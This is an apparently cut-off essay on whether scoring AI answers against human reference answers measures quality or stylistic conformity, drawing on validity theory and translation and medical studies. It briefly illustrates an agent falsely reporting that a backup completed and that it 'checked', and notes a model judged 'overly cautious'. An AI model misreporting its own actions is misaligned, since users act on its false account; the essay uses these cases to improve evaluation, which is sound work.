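# Scoring AI Answers Against Human-Written Reference Answers: Does the Score Measure Quality or Conformity to a Style?

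## What a score against a reference answer is meant to measure

Evaluators often test an AI system by comparing its output with a reference answer (sometimes called a gold-standard answer) that a person wrote or approved beforehand. The best-known measure of this kind for machine translation, BLEU, dates from 2002, and a similar one for text summarisation, ROUGE, dates from 2004. Both count the words and word sequences that an output shares with a human text. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers designed most such measures for particular tasks, so it is doubtful how well they work for others. Developers now apply the method to assistants that answer open questions, where a good answer can take many forms.

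A reference answer contains facts, but its tone, length, layout and favorite phrases also reflect its writer's idea of how an AI system should sound. An output can therefore score well because it gets the facts right or because its style resembles the reference answer's, and an evaluator can't tell which from the score alone. To separate the two, the evaluator first has to decide what the score should measure.

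### How the scoring works

The evaluator collects a set of prompts and obtains a reference answer for each. For prompt number i, call the output yᵢ and the reference answer rᵢ. A scoring rule s turns the pair into a number, say between 0 and 1, and the system's reported score is the average over all n prompts:

S = [s(y₁, r₁) + s(y₂, r₂) + … + s(yₙ, rₙ)] / n

A model's output varies from run to run, so evaluators often try each prompt several times and average over the tries as well.

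The three main kinds of scoring rule are similarity scores, judge models and rubrics. A similarity score measures the word overlap between the output and the reference answer, or the closeness of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A judge model is a second language model, prompted to read the output alongside the reference answer and grade it. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with points, that a person or a judge model checks one by one. Rubrics don't require a reference answer, but many take their criteria from one, and their scores then depend on it as much as a similarity score does.

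On many tests, style doesn't affect the score. If the right answer to a sum is 42, the tone of the response makes no difference. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard test sets) for language models and found that 81.3% scored at least some items by exact matching, and 40.7% used only that method. But 46.4% included free-response items, and 17.1% used a judge model for at least part of the scoring. The reviewed articles date from 2018 to 2024, so the share using judge models is probably higher now.

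### Three answers about a backup

A small example shows what can happen with free responses. A user asks an AI agent, a system that can operate software as well as write, whether last night's backup ran. It failed because the disk was full, and the last good copy is Monday's. The evaluator has this reference answer on file:

Last night's backup did not complete because the disk was full. I can run it again if you would like.

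One system produces Answer A, which is correct and plain:

> No. The disk filled up, so the backup failed. The last good copy is from Monday.

Another produces Answer B, which is wrong and in the reference answer's manner:

> I checked the backup and it did complete last night. Let me know if you would like me to run it again.

Answer B is the reference answer with six words removed, including "not", so a user who believes it will carry on without a copy of yesterday's work. Answer A uses almost none of the reference answer's phrasing and includes a fact that the reference answer lacks. Answer A is the better answer, but a given scoring rule may not score it higher.

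### Two assumptions

All three kinds of scoring assume that the reference answer is good and that closeness to it, however the rule defines closeness, indicates quality. Oliva and colleagues state the second assumption explicitly when they describe the traditional method, which treats higher similarity as a sign of better output. Even a more capable judge model relies on this assumption, because it treats the reference answer as authoritative. So does a rubric drawn from a reference answer, because its criteria reflect what the writer included or left out.

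Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Scoring by closeness of wording would favour Answer B over Answer A even if the reference answer were flawless. A poor reference answer would bias every score towards its mistakes, even under a rule that compared only facts. The reference answer in the backup example is already flawed, because it offers to run the backup again, and a second run will also fail unless somebody frees space on the full disk. An output that proposed freeing space would be less like the reference answer but more useful to the user.

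The method still has considerable advantages. Human grading is expensive and slow. A reference answer records one informed person's judgment so that anyone can reuse it, and it holds every system to the same standard. Closeness to the reference is also a reasonably good way to identify very bad outputs, since an output about the weather is far from the backup reference and is bad. In a 2017 comparison surveyed by Oliva and colleagues, word-based measures identified weak systems fairly well but struggled to separate middling outputs from good ones.

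Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the developer of the Claude models, recommends having a reference solution for every task. This is a known output that passes every check, which proves that the task is solvable and that the checks work. Using a reference this way does not require assuming that outputs closer to it are better. The guide acknowledges that many conversational tasks have several correct solutions. In one simulated airline task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy and failed the test as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the user. Anthropic is judging its own model here, and an airline might view the loophole differently, but a test that fixes the right answer in advance cannot give credit for a better one.

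### What psychologists mean by validity

Psychologists faced this problem decades before language models existed. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used the word "construct" for a postulated attribute of people, such as anxiety proneness, that is reflected in test performance. Anxiety can't be measured directly the way height can. The correctness or usefulness of an answer is a construct in much the same sense, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) likewise treats a language model's capabilities as theoretical quantities that can't be measured directly. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct.

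For Cronbach and Meehl, the question of construct validity arises whenever testers have no outside standard, or criterion, that they accept as fully adequate. People write reference answers because they care about correctness or usefulness and need something to compare with. Hardly anyone defines a good answer as one that resembles the reference answer, and an evaluator who did would have nothing to investigate.

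A criterion may be no more accurate than the test it is used to check. In the paper's example, a tester wants to know whether counting the dots in one figure of a psychological test indicates "compulsive rigidity", and uses a psychiatrist's rating of that trait as the criterion. One patient counts no dots and seems easy-going, yet the psychiatrist rates the patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl see no reason to think that straightening a blotter is a better sample of rigidity than counting dots. On their view, the rating and the test are two samples of one trait, and calling one of them the criterion doesn't make it more accurate. Similarly, a reference answer is one informed person's sample of what a good answer looks like, and some of its features may be poor indicators of quality.

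Evaluators can still start from imperfect reference answers. Cronbach and Meehl also describe how a good measure can develop from a poor criterion. People first checked thermometers against their own sense of hot and cold, and psychologists first valued the Binet intelligence scale because its results tended to agree with teachers' opinions. Both instruments later became more trusted than those judgments. But people came to trust the thermometer because of independent evidence, such as the steady melting points of materials and the behaviour of gases. Evaluators have no such evidence if they only compare a score with more answers by the same writers.

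Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service reworked these ideas into the account that most later writers start from. Messick (1987), in *Validity*, argued that there is only one type of validity, construct validity, and that it calls for several lines of evidence. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of the meaning people attach to scores, not of the test itself. For reference answers, this means the same average score might be good evidence that a system follows a company's house style but poor evidence that it tells users the truth about their backups.

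Messick names two ways a score can go wrong, and holds that every assessment suffers from both. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of what it should cover. An evaluator measuring usefulness should credit Answer A for including Monday's copy, which matters a great deal to somebody who has lost a file, but the reference answer doesn't mention it, so Answer A gets no credit for it. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores differ because of something outside the construct. This can make a test too hard for some people, as when a test of subject knowledge uses such difficult prose that poor readers fail it, or too easy, as when pupils already know the passage in a reading test. Comparison with the reference creates irrelevant difficulty for an assistant that writes like Answer A and irrelevant easiness for one that writes like Answer B.

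Messick describes this unwanted variance as reliable, and that matters for anyone who hopes that a large test set will wash it out. Suppose, as a simple model, that the score on prompt i is

sᵢ = a·qᵢ + b·mᵢ + eᵢ

where q is the quality of the output, m is its style match (how closely it resembles the reference answer in tone, length, layout and phrasing, apart from content), e is random noise, and a and b are the weights that the scoring rule in effect gives to quality and style match. Write Q and M for a system's averages over all prompts. The expected gap between two systems is then

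a(Q₁ − Q₂) + b(M₁ − M₂)

Adding prompts reduces the noise but doesn't change the style term. If the two systems match the style of the reference answers equally well, M₁ − M₂ is zero and style doesn't affect the ranking, even though every score includes some reward for it. If only one system has learned the reference writers' style, the ranking can be wrong, and the error bars won't show this because they measure only the noise.

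### What builders of benchmarks check

The review by Bean and colleagues gives some idea of how often people who build tests for language models ask these questions. Twenty-nine expert reviewers coded 445 articles, screened from 46,114 at six leading conferences. Most of the articles, 78.2%, defined what they set out to measure, though 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The coding took judgment, and agreement was moderate on a random sample of 46 papers that reviewers coded twice. The review also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review. Still, only a large error would overturn the finding that nearly half of the articles gave no evidence that their benchmark was valid.

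They advise first defining the phenomenon exactly, including what it excludes, and then measuring only that. Their examples include output format. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a structured format, and a model can get the format wrong even when its answer is right. Scoring answers on a style that the prompt didn't request creates the same problem.

A benchmark can reproduce the same score every time while covering too little of what it should, so repeatability does not prove that a score measures its intended construct (*EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) returns to two older tests of whether it does. Different measures of one construct should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from measures of something else (discriminant validity). In the backup example, scores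 should agree with a separate check of each output against the backup log, and among equally correct outputs, they should not rise with how closely the style matches the reference.

*Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) borrows from economists who ask people what they would pay for something and need to know whether the answers mean anything. Its most useful check requires no true answer, only a prediction about what should change a response. The paper applies this check to what models say, but the reasoning works for scores too. Removing the "not" from a correct answer about the backup should lower its score, while rewriting the original in plainer English should not change it.

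Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, require a judge model's verdict to stay the same when an edit leaves the construct alone and to change when an edit changes the construct. A judge that never changed its verdict would meet the first requirement and fail the second. Across seven judge models and four domains, at settings where verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the edits that left the construct alone, they changed after only 31.9% of the edits that altered it. The task was to spot scientific claims that went beyond their evidence, so the figures may not hold for chat answers. They do show that a judge's consistency under changes of wording is weak evidence that it notices changes of substance.

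In the same paper, a simple predictor that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public sets that researchers use to check judge models. Choosing between two answers at random would reproduce about half. One of the sets consisted of human votes. A judge model can therefore agree with the labels partly by responding to surface form, so agreement with people doesn't establish what a score measures.

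### When style is part of what the score should measure

Style is sometimes part of what a score should measure. A company may want every customer message in its house style, and a tool for distressed callers may need a gentle tone. Anthropic's sample evaluation of a support agent checks whether the agent showed empathy for the customer's frustration as well as whether it processed the refund. Leaving tone out of such a test would be construct underrepresentation.

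Messick calls the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". In his example from school mathematics, skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is a proper part of what American mathematics teachers called "mathematical power", which covers both knowledge and communication. Whether the skill is relevant therefore depends on the construct being measured, even when the pupil's paper is the same. Chen and colleagues build this into their definitions, where a change of register is harmless if the criterion is how well a claim fits its evidence but counts as a real change if the criterion is tone.

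How an answer is written always matters, because people read answers and a clumsy one wastes their time. That is a reason to score clarity, but not to score how closely an answer resembles one writer's way of being clear. Answer A is clearer than the reference answer by most standards and looks very little like it.

A reference answer doesn't show which of its features count. "Let me know if you would like me to run it again" might be a service the user needs, a courtesy the company insists on, or a habit of the writer's, and a scoring rule that compares whole texts will treat it the same way in each case. So the evaluator has to write down which features of manner count, and why, before scoring begins, because afterwards it is too easy to find a reason for whatever the favoured system did. The system should know the requirements too. Anthropic holds that everything a grader checks should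 be clear from the task description, and mentions coding tasks whose tests assumed a particular file path that the task never specified. A system graded on an unstated house style has the same problem.

Some wording that looks like a matter of style is part of an answer's content. "The backup probably failed" is softer than "the backup failed", but it also makes a weaker claim. Chen and colleagues deliberately exclude hedging from their list of harmless edits. "I checked the backup" sounds like a polite opening, but it is a claim about what the agent did, and it is false if the agent never checked.

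The specification below is for an evaluator who wants to know whether an answer correctly tells the user what happened to last night's backup and why. Required features must be present. Permitted features may be present or absent without affecting the score, but the scorer still has to read them, because anything the answer states must be true. Irrelevant features should not affect the score. By this specification, Answer A and the reference answer pass, and Answer B fails. A different purpose would change how features are classified. If the score measured how well an answer helps people recover lost files, the date of the last good copy would be required and the reference answer would fail. If the company required every message to end with an offer of help, Answer A would rightly lose credit.

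| Feature of the answer | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Says that last night's backup did not complete | Required | This is what the user asked |
| Gives the full disk as the cause | Required | The user has to fix it before another run can work |
| Contains no false statement, including about what the agent did | Required | The user will act on the answer |
| Expresses no more and no less certainty than the log supports | Required | A hedge changes the claim |
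| Gives Monday as the date of the last good copy | Permitted | Helpful, but outside the question |
| Says that the agent checked | Permitted | Adds nothing to the result, and must be true |
| Offers a next step | Permitted | The user can ask for one |
| First-person or impersonal phrasing | Irrelevant | No house style applies |
| Wording of the opening and the close | Irrelevant | No house style applies |
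| Length and number of sentences, if the required facts are there | Irrelevant | Any short answer serves this user |

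## How reference answers are written and what the writers read first

A specification like the one for the backup question determines what an answer must contain, but the writer still chooses the words. A writer who starts from a blank page uses familiar phrasing. One who has just read an assistant's outputs also has recent examples of how assistants phrase things, and one who is correcting an output already has most of the sentence. Wording from any of these sources can end up in the reference answer.

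### Five ways to write one answer

The answers below are invented, but each could plausibly result from one way of writing reference answers. They all give the same facts about the backup.

| What the writer does | A plausible reference answer |
|---|---|
| Writes from scratch, knowing only the question and the facts | No, it failed. The disk was full. |
| Works from a source text, here a log entry that reads "job terminated: insufficient disk space" | Last night's backup job terminated because of insufficient disk space. |
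| Reads typical outputs first, then writes | Unfortunately, last night's backup did not complete because the disk was full. Would you like help freeing up space? |
| Corrects an output that said the backup had worked | Your backup failed last night because the disk was full. Let me know if you need anything else. |
| Paraphrases an existing reference answer | There was no room left on the disk, so last night's backup never finished. |

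The corrected output is the clearest example of how this can distort a score. Suppose the assistant had written, wrongly, "Your backup ran successfully last night. Let me know if you need anything else." Machine translation researchers measure the distance between an output and its corrected version with the translation edit rate (TER). This is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions, substitutions and shifts that turns the output into the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference. The editor made seven edits, and the corrected version has 18 words, so the edit rate is 7/18, or about 0.39.

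If another system correctly answers "No. The disk filled up, so the backup failed," its edit rate against the same reference is above 0.8. By this measure, the false draft is much closer to the reference than the true answer is, because the editor started from the false draft.

### What editors leave in place

Editing is popular because it's quick and because editing a decent draft often produces a better answer than starting from nothing. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons at an Indian hospital to answer 144 common questions from cataract patients. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by the language model GPT-4o, and a third told the model how to revise its draft. Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rated both kinds of AI-assisted answer more accurate, more complete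 and less likely to cause harm than the answers written from scratch.

The assisted answers were also much longer. Answers averaged 335 characters when doctors edited a draft directly, compared with 90 when they wrote from scratch. The doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they were given to edit (23.6%) and approved the rest as GPT-4o had written them. If a developer used these answers as references, a system that repeated GPT-4o's drafts word for word would get a perfect similarity score on most of the test.

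The doctors left some statements in the drafts that they didn't fully agree with. One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but let a draft's advice of one week stand because it was "not completely wrong". Another doctor said of the drafts, "It changes our mindset." People who see a proposed answer first tend to stay near it, an effect called anchoring.

Doctors took 28 seconds per answer on average when they edited drafts directly, compared with 52 seconds when they wrote answers themselves. But the drafts they changed took 50 seconds each, so nearly all the saving came from drafts they approved unchanged. An evaluator who switches to editing to save money is therefore relying mostly on doctors approving drafts without changes.

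When the doctors did edit, they fixed visible faults in the model's manner, cutting repetition and removing almost every closing line that told patients to consult their doctor. One complained that patients want a definite answer about swimming and that the AI is "overly cautious and ambivalent". These edits shortened the changed drafts from 356 characters to 264, still almost three times the average length of an answer written from scratch. Reference answers made this way are shaped by one system's faults as well as by good practice. A later system with different faults might not be marked down for them, since no editor was looking for them.

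Editing an AI draft can also lead people to write their own sentences in the AI's style. One doctor disliked direct editing because each new sentence had to be "of the same grammatical standard as the AI answer". Anchoring has limits, though, because doctors who strongly disagreed with a draft usually deleted it all and started again.

The 90-character answers are not a reliable guide to what doctors naturally want to say, because typing is a chore, three of the nine did one session on their phones, and some worried about forgetting things. Sharma and colleagues also used a convenience sample from one hospital, and no patients rated the answers. Still, the experiment is more relevant to AI assistants than most of the evidence on post-editing, because it concerns open-ended answers to real users' questions.

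Editors also differ from one another. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, gave machine translations of scientific abstracts to 16 specialists in language processing and four people with a background in translation or linguistics to edit. Both groups had the same instructions, and neither knew which system had produced each text. On the 24 texts that both groups edited, the machine translations averaged 175 words, the specialists' versions 196 and the other group's 177. The two groups' versions also differed in terminology and fluency. Many of the specialists were editing translations of their own papers, so they may have had more to add. Even so, two companies could correct the same outputs under the same instructions and get noticeably different reference answers.

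### Old post-edits and a newer model

Companies replace their systems more often than they can afford to replace their human-edited texts. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon's translation service, examined what happens when post-edits, which are professionals' corrections of an old system's output, become the standard for a new system. The study took 24,220 segments from a large stock of post-edited English-to-Hindi translations. It measured the edit rate from the old system's output to the post-edit, and from a newer model's output to the same post-edit. The newer model was GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI whose translations the editors had never seen.

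The post-edits were closer to the old system's output than to the newer model's. The mean edit rate was 0.426 for the old system and 0.517 for the newer model, and the medians were 0.379 and 0.500. The post-edit was closer to the old output in 55.3% of segments, closer to the new output in 23.7%, and equally close to both in the rest. Dhaipule and colleagues had kept only segments in which the editor had modernised the style or tidied the punctuation. A random sample would include more segments that editors had barely changed, so its post-edits would probably be even closer to the old output.

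They argue that the two distances should be comparable if editors had worked independently of the old output. This is nearly right, but the old system's output might happen to resemble a Hindi translator's work, with formal vocabulary and literal sentence order, which would put it closer to any human translation. A few hundred translations written without seeing either system's output would distinguish the two explanations, but the comparison includes none. Given how post-editing works, anchoring is still the more likely explanation for most of the gap.

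The study's main purpose was to find a way to train the newer model on these old corrections without making it imitate them. The method, StalePO, lowers the model's probability of producing either the old output or the post-edit, and favours a larger drop for the old output. It also keeps the model close to its own original answers. A judge model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) measured quality by checking each translation on seven points, including accuracy, fluency and adherence to the company's style guide, without using the post-edits. The main result is the share of segments that passed all seven checks.

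The table shows the change in that share alongside three scores that do use the post-edits as references: BLEU, chrF (which counts shared character sequences), and COMET (a trained model that compares meaning). Higher is better for all three.

| Model | Change in share passing all checks (percentage points) | BLEU | chrF | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model, no further training | 0 | 37.4 | 55.6 | 83.6 |
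| Trained to imitate the post-edits | +1.8 | 45.8 | 59.7 | 83.7 |
| Standard preference training (DPO) | −0.4 | 39.1 | 56.4 | 83.8 |
| StalePO without its word-by-word limit (BAPO-Down) | +7.4 | 41.0 | 52.3 | 83.1 |
| StalePO | +14.9 | 36.4 | 52.2 | 82.9 |

StalePO had the largest gain in quality but came last of the eight models in the study on BLEU, chrF and COMET. Professional translators checked 2,000 segments by the same seven criteria and found a gain of 13.8 points, which confirms the improvement the judge model found. A developer who chose a model by its score against the post-edits would have picked the one that imitates them instead of the best one.

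Most of the gain came from style and fluency. Amazon's guide calls for conversational Hindi, including English words such as "enter" spelled out in Hindi script, but the post-edits used as references often kept a formal Hindi word instead. Scoring against them therefore penalised the style Amazon had asked for. That is a clear failure, but it comes from a conflict between two styles and doesn't show that the scores were wrong about accuracy. StalePO's pass rate on accuracy fell by 5.4 points in the judge model's ratings and 3.5 in the translators', mostly because it left short passages untranslated, so some of its lower score against the references may be deserved.

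The results also call for caution because they come from one company testing its own method on translation, and company policy kept the absolute pass rates secret. The model with the highest BLEU score had been trained to reproduce this kind of post-edit, so its lead is unsurprising, and the other baselines had learned from the same post-edits. The BLEU ranking was also correct in at least one comparison, since BAPO-Down, the second-best method, scored 3.6 points higher than the untrained model and improved real quality.

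A bigger gap is that nobody scored these models against references written from scratch, so it's hard to say how much of the damage comes from post-editing and how much from comparing words. The effect could be larger or smaller for open-ended answers. Translations are all somewhat alike because they have to follow the source sentence, but answers to a user's question can vary more. An existing draft might therefore have more influence on an answer than on a translation, though this is a guess.

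### Paraphrasing as a remedy

The source text influences how translators write, even if they never see a machine's output. Their translations tend to follow its word order, borrow its vocabulary and simplify, a pattern linguists call translationese. This resembles anchoring on a draft, although the source text is in another language.

*APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases* (Freitag, Caswell and Roy, 2019) describes a model trained to rewrite machine translations as more natural German. On one set of English news sentences, with human translations into German as the references, the rewriting lowered BLEU from 38.2 to 32.2. Yet human raters found the rewritten text slightly more fluent (4.59 against 4.49 out of 5) and slightly more accurate.

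Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, worked with 1,997 English news sentences from the 2019 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. They added three sets of German reference translations to the competition's own. For the first, they paid ten professional linguists to translate the sentences, banned dictionaries and machine translation, and used software that blocked copying and pasting. They shuffled the sentences so that no single translator's habits would run through a whole article. A different group of linguists then produced the other two sets by paraphrasing the competition's references and the new translations.

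The instructions mattered a lot. In a trial on 100 sentences, linguists who were asked only to paraphrase changed very little, and the scores hardly moved. The final instructions told them to paraphrase "as much as possible" without changing the meaning. They were to read the sentence several times, note the key concepts, write a new version without looking at the original, and then compare the two and change any phrases that were still too similar. The instructions encouraged synonyms, a new starting point and a different sentence structure.

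Human raters scored each set from 0 to 100 for adequacy, meaning how well it conveyed the source. Freitag and colleagues then used each set to compute BLEU for the 22 competing systems and compared the resulting ranking with the human judges' ranking. Both correlations in the table equal 1 when the two rankings agree completely.

| Reference set | Adequacy | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation |
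|---|---|---|---|
| Original competition references | 85.3 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Second set of translations | 86.7 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the original references | 81.8 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the second set | 80.8 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

The set that gave the best ranking was therefore not the set that raters thought most accurate. Freitag and colleagues suspect that raters find it easier to approve a translation that follows the source word by word, so part of the drop in adequacy may be an artefact. But a heavy paraphrase can also lose meaning, so an evaluator who uses paraphrased references should check for lost meaning.

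Over all 22 systems the gain is small, because any sensible measure can separate a very good system from a very bad one. Kendall correlation rises from 0.72 to 0.79, which puts about eight more of the 231 pairs of systems in the right order. The later part of the paper looks at the best systems, which are harder to rank, and there the paraphrased references make a bigger difference. People rated Facebook's system highest. Among the top seven, BLEU ranked it sixth with the original references and first with the paraphrased ones. The paraphrased references also put the other six in the same order as the human ratings, apart from ties. The margins were thin, since the paraphrased scores ran only from 13.3 to 15.1.

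A second test used three systems that Freitag and colleagues had built themselves, two of them with techniques known to produce more natural German. Human raters ranked those two above the plain system. BLEU ranked the plain system first when it used the original references, but it matched the human raters' order for all three when it used the paraphrases. Paraphrasing also raised the Kendall correlation on the previous year's competition, from 0.75 to 0.91.

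The matching word sequences help explain why. The most frequent match of four words or punctuation marks between Facebook's output and the standard references was the German for ", he said." With the paraphrased references, the most frequent matches included "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the German for "7.5 magnitude earthquake". Paraphrasing had removed many of the easy matches on stock phrases, and the remaining matches had more to do with content.

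The same group then tested whether better references lead to better systems. In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the winning English-German system of 2019 step by step, keeping whatever raised BLEU, once with standard references and once with paraphrased ones. The system tuned on paraphrases scored lower on BLEU with standard references (39.8 against 45.0). But professional linguists rated its quality higher, 4.72 against 4.27 on a six-point scale, and preferred its fluency in 63.8% of comparisons against 27.2%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the references changed the system, and the linguists preferred the result.

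Human paraphrasing is expensive, so others have tried to automate it. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020) tested machine-made paraphrases as extra references for translation into English. According to a later summary in *Improving Metrics for Speech Translation* (2023), the approach brings slight gains, and carefully instructed professionals do better than automatic methods. Today's language models paraphrase far better than those of 2020. But a model that rewrites a reference answer may also add its own style, and similar models could then score higher because they share that style.

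All of this evidence comes from translation. It may also apply to assistants, because answers to any task should earn less credit for stock phrases when they are scored against a heavily reworded reference answer. This argument is sensible, but somebody should test it on open-ended answers before relying on it.

### When more references help

Adding better reference answers does not remove a biased one's influence when an output gets credit for matching any of them. Freitag and colleagues scored against both standard translations at once and got a Kendall correlation of 0.75, slightly worse than with the second set alone. The two translations shared the same translationese, so together they rewarded it just as much. Using all four sets also gave 0.75. The added paraphrases changed little because the standard translations already supplied most of the matches.

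Using only the better-rated of the two standard translations for each sentence worked better, giving a Kendall correlation of 0.78. That was still no higher than the correlation for the single paraphrased set, which cost less than half as much as a combined set of paraphrases.

The best evidence on open-ended answers comes from medicine. In *MORQA*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) collected several answers by medical professionals to each patient's question and varied how many of those answers a judge model could see. The figures below are average correlations between the judge model's grades and doctors' ratings.

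| Judge model and subject | No reference | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, wound care | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, wound care | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, dermatology | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, dermatology | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The first reference answer helped in every case, which is a good argument for having at least one. Further answers helped steadily in wound care but not in dermatology, where Yim and colleagues suggest that the experts' answers varied too much. The benefit may be overstated, because the doctors who supplied the ratings could see the reference answers, so their ratings were not independent of them. The judge models are also much weaker than those of 2026, which may need less help from reference answers.

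In the same paper, the researchers held out one expert's wound-care answer and scored it against the other two experts' answers, as if a system had written it. In English, the held-out expert answers got a BLEU score of 0.047 and GPT-4o's answers got 0.062, although experts accepted the held-out answers 97.5% of the time and gave GPT-4o a lower score of 0.86. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-4o's answers were scored against three references and the expert's against two. Even so, good answers by different doctors can share very few words, and a handful of references won't cover all the acceptable ways to write an answer.

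### Writers who only read outputs

Much less is known about how outputs affect a writer who reads a batch of them, then writes without a draft or the outputs in view. The writer may learn from them how an assistant is supposed to sound, including the opening apology and the closing offer of help. Or the writer may react against an irritating habit in the outputs and write answers that are too short. A reviewer can introduce the same expectations later by keeping the answers that sound right for an assistant. The final set will then lean towards that sound, even if the writers submitted varied answers and never saw an output.

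One experiment comes fairly close to testing how reading AI output affects the people who write reference answers. *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (2024) compared cardiologists' answers written before and after they saw the response of AMIE, a medical AI system. Specialist evaluators judged that over 63% of the answers improved and under 4% got worse, and they preferred the assisted answers in all ten areas they assessed. AMIE's own answers contained clinically significant errors more often than the cardiologists' did, so the cardiologists apparently used its help without adopting many of its mistakes. This is the best case for letting writers see outputs. But the evaluators judged medical quality, so their preferences don't show whether the cardiologists' wording also moved towards AMIE's.

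Evidence on how model output affects people's choices is easier to find than evidence on how it affects their prose. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions unaided, then saw a model's choice with its sources and gave a final answer. According to the title, this made them more accurate but also led them to rely on the model when it was wrong. It's reasonable to expect a similar effect on wording, because most people are less careful about their phrasing than about their diagnosis, but multiple-choice questions can't confirm that.

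Some writers use a language model to produce their answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40% of crowdworkers were using language models to produce text. A reference answer written this way is model output presented as human writing. Researchers respond by disabling copy and paste, showing prompts as images and giving explicit instructions, and the survey concludes that these measures reduce the problem but don't end it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) blocked copying and pasting and added several bot checks when it recruited 165 people in the United States to label texts. Even with copying and pasting blocked, a writer can retype an answer from a phone.

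Human readers may catch some of this. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that frequent users of ChatGPT for writing detect AI-written text accurately, and most of the readers in the study had professional editing or writing experience. But people who know the style well enough to spot it may also be more likely to write in it, so it would be safer to employ them as checkers than as writers.

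By 2026, most professional writers have probably read a chatbot's answer, so "from scratch" can only mean that the writer saw no chatbot outputs for this job.

### A procedure for commissioning reference answers

An evaluator can act on most of this without waiting for better evidence.

1. Give writers the question, the facts and the specification, and keep them away from outputs. If outputs contain useful facts that a writer might miss, have somebody else list those facts in note form, check them and pass on only the notes. This borrows from the paraphrasing instructions, where linguists noted the key concepts and wrote without looking at the original.
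2. Use writers with different backgrounds, and spread each topic among them so that one person's habits don't dominate it. Choose reviewers in the same way, and ask them to reject an answer for a breach of the specification but not for sounding unlike an assistant.
3. State the required content separately from the required manner, as the specification for the backup question does. Unless the instructions say that no house style applies, many writers will guess at one.
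4. Record what each writer saw. The record should name any system whose outputs the writer read or edited, its version and the date, any other tools the writer used, and the original draft in the case of a post-edit. Amazon could compare its post-edits with the old system only because it had kept the old outputs.
5. Run a nearness test before using the answers.

The nearness test is Amazon's comparison with a control added. Let d(A, r) be the edit rate from system A's output to reference answer r, and let B be a system whose outputs no writer saw. For each reference answer, compute

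N = d(B, r) − d(A, r)

A positive N means the reference answer is closer to A. Amazon's figures give an average of 0.517 − 0.426 = 0.091. A may be naturally closer to human writing, so the evaluator also needs some reference answers by people who saw neither system. If N is about the same for both groups, seeing A probably made little difference to the wording. Edit rate measures only shared words and word order, so it will miss a borrowed tone or layout. The evaluator can easily make the same comparison for length, the number of bullet points and the share of answers that end with an offer of help.

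Even with a control group, the comparison can mislead if the people who saw outputs were different to begin with. A trial that assigns writers at random solves this. One group of writers gets only the question and the facts. Another first reads a set of A's outputs to other questions, and a third reads A's output to the question at hand. All of them answer the same questions under the same instructions, and each writer stays in one group, because nobody can unread an output. The effect of exposure is then

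E = (average N for writers who saw A) − (average N for writers who saw no outputs)

The evaluator should calculate uncertainty from the number of writers, since 500 answers by four people are a sample of only four writers. It also helps to show some writers B's outputs instead of A's. If reading the outputs influences what people write, these writers' answers should be more like B's outputs.

Some writers might change their style merely because they know that a text they read came from an AI system. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared people who labelled texts unaided with people who saw a language model's suggested labels. Only some of those who saw suggestions were told that they came from AI. A trial of writers could use the same design with sample answers to check for this effect.

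Two further measurements would help the evaluator decide whether to keep writers away from outputs. The evaluator can score A and B against each group's reference answers and see whether the gap between the systems changes. A shift in wording that never affects a ranking may not be worth the effort of preventing. People who don't know which group wrote what can also rate the reference answers for correctness and completeness. The doctors who worked from drafts produced better answers than those who started from nothing, so keeping writers away from outputs may well make the reference answers worse, and these ratings would measure by how much.

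## Checking that the reference answers are better than the answers being scored

Even a carefully commissioned reference answer may not be better than the outputs an evaluator compares with it. Evaluators could reasonably assume it was better when AI systems were weak, but with strong systems they have to check, because a score based on closeness to the reference answer can't show that an output is better.

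### The reference answer as a ceiling

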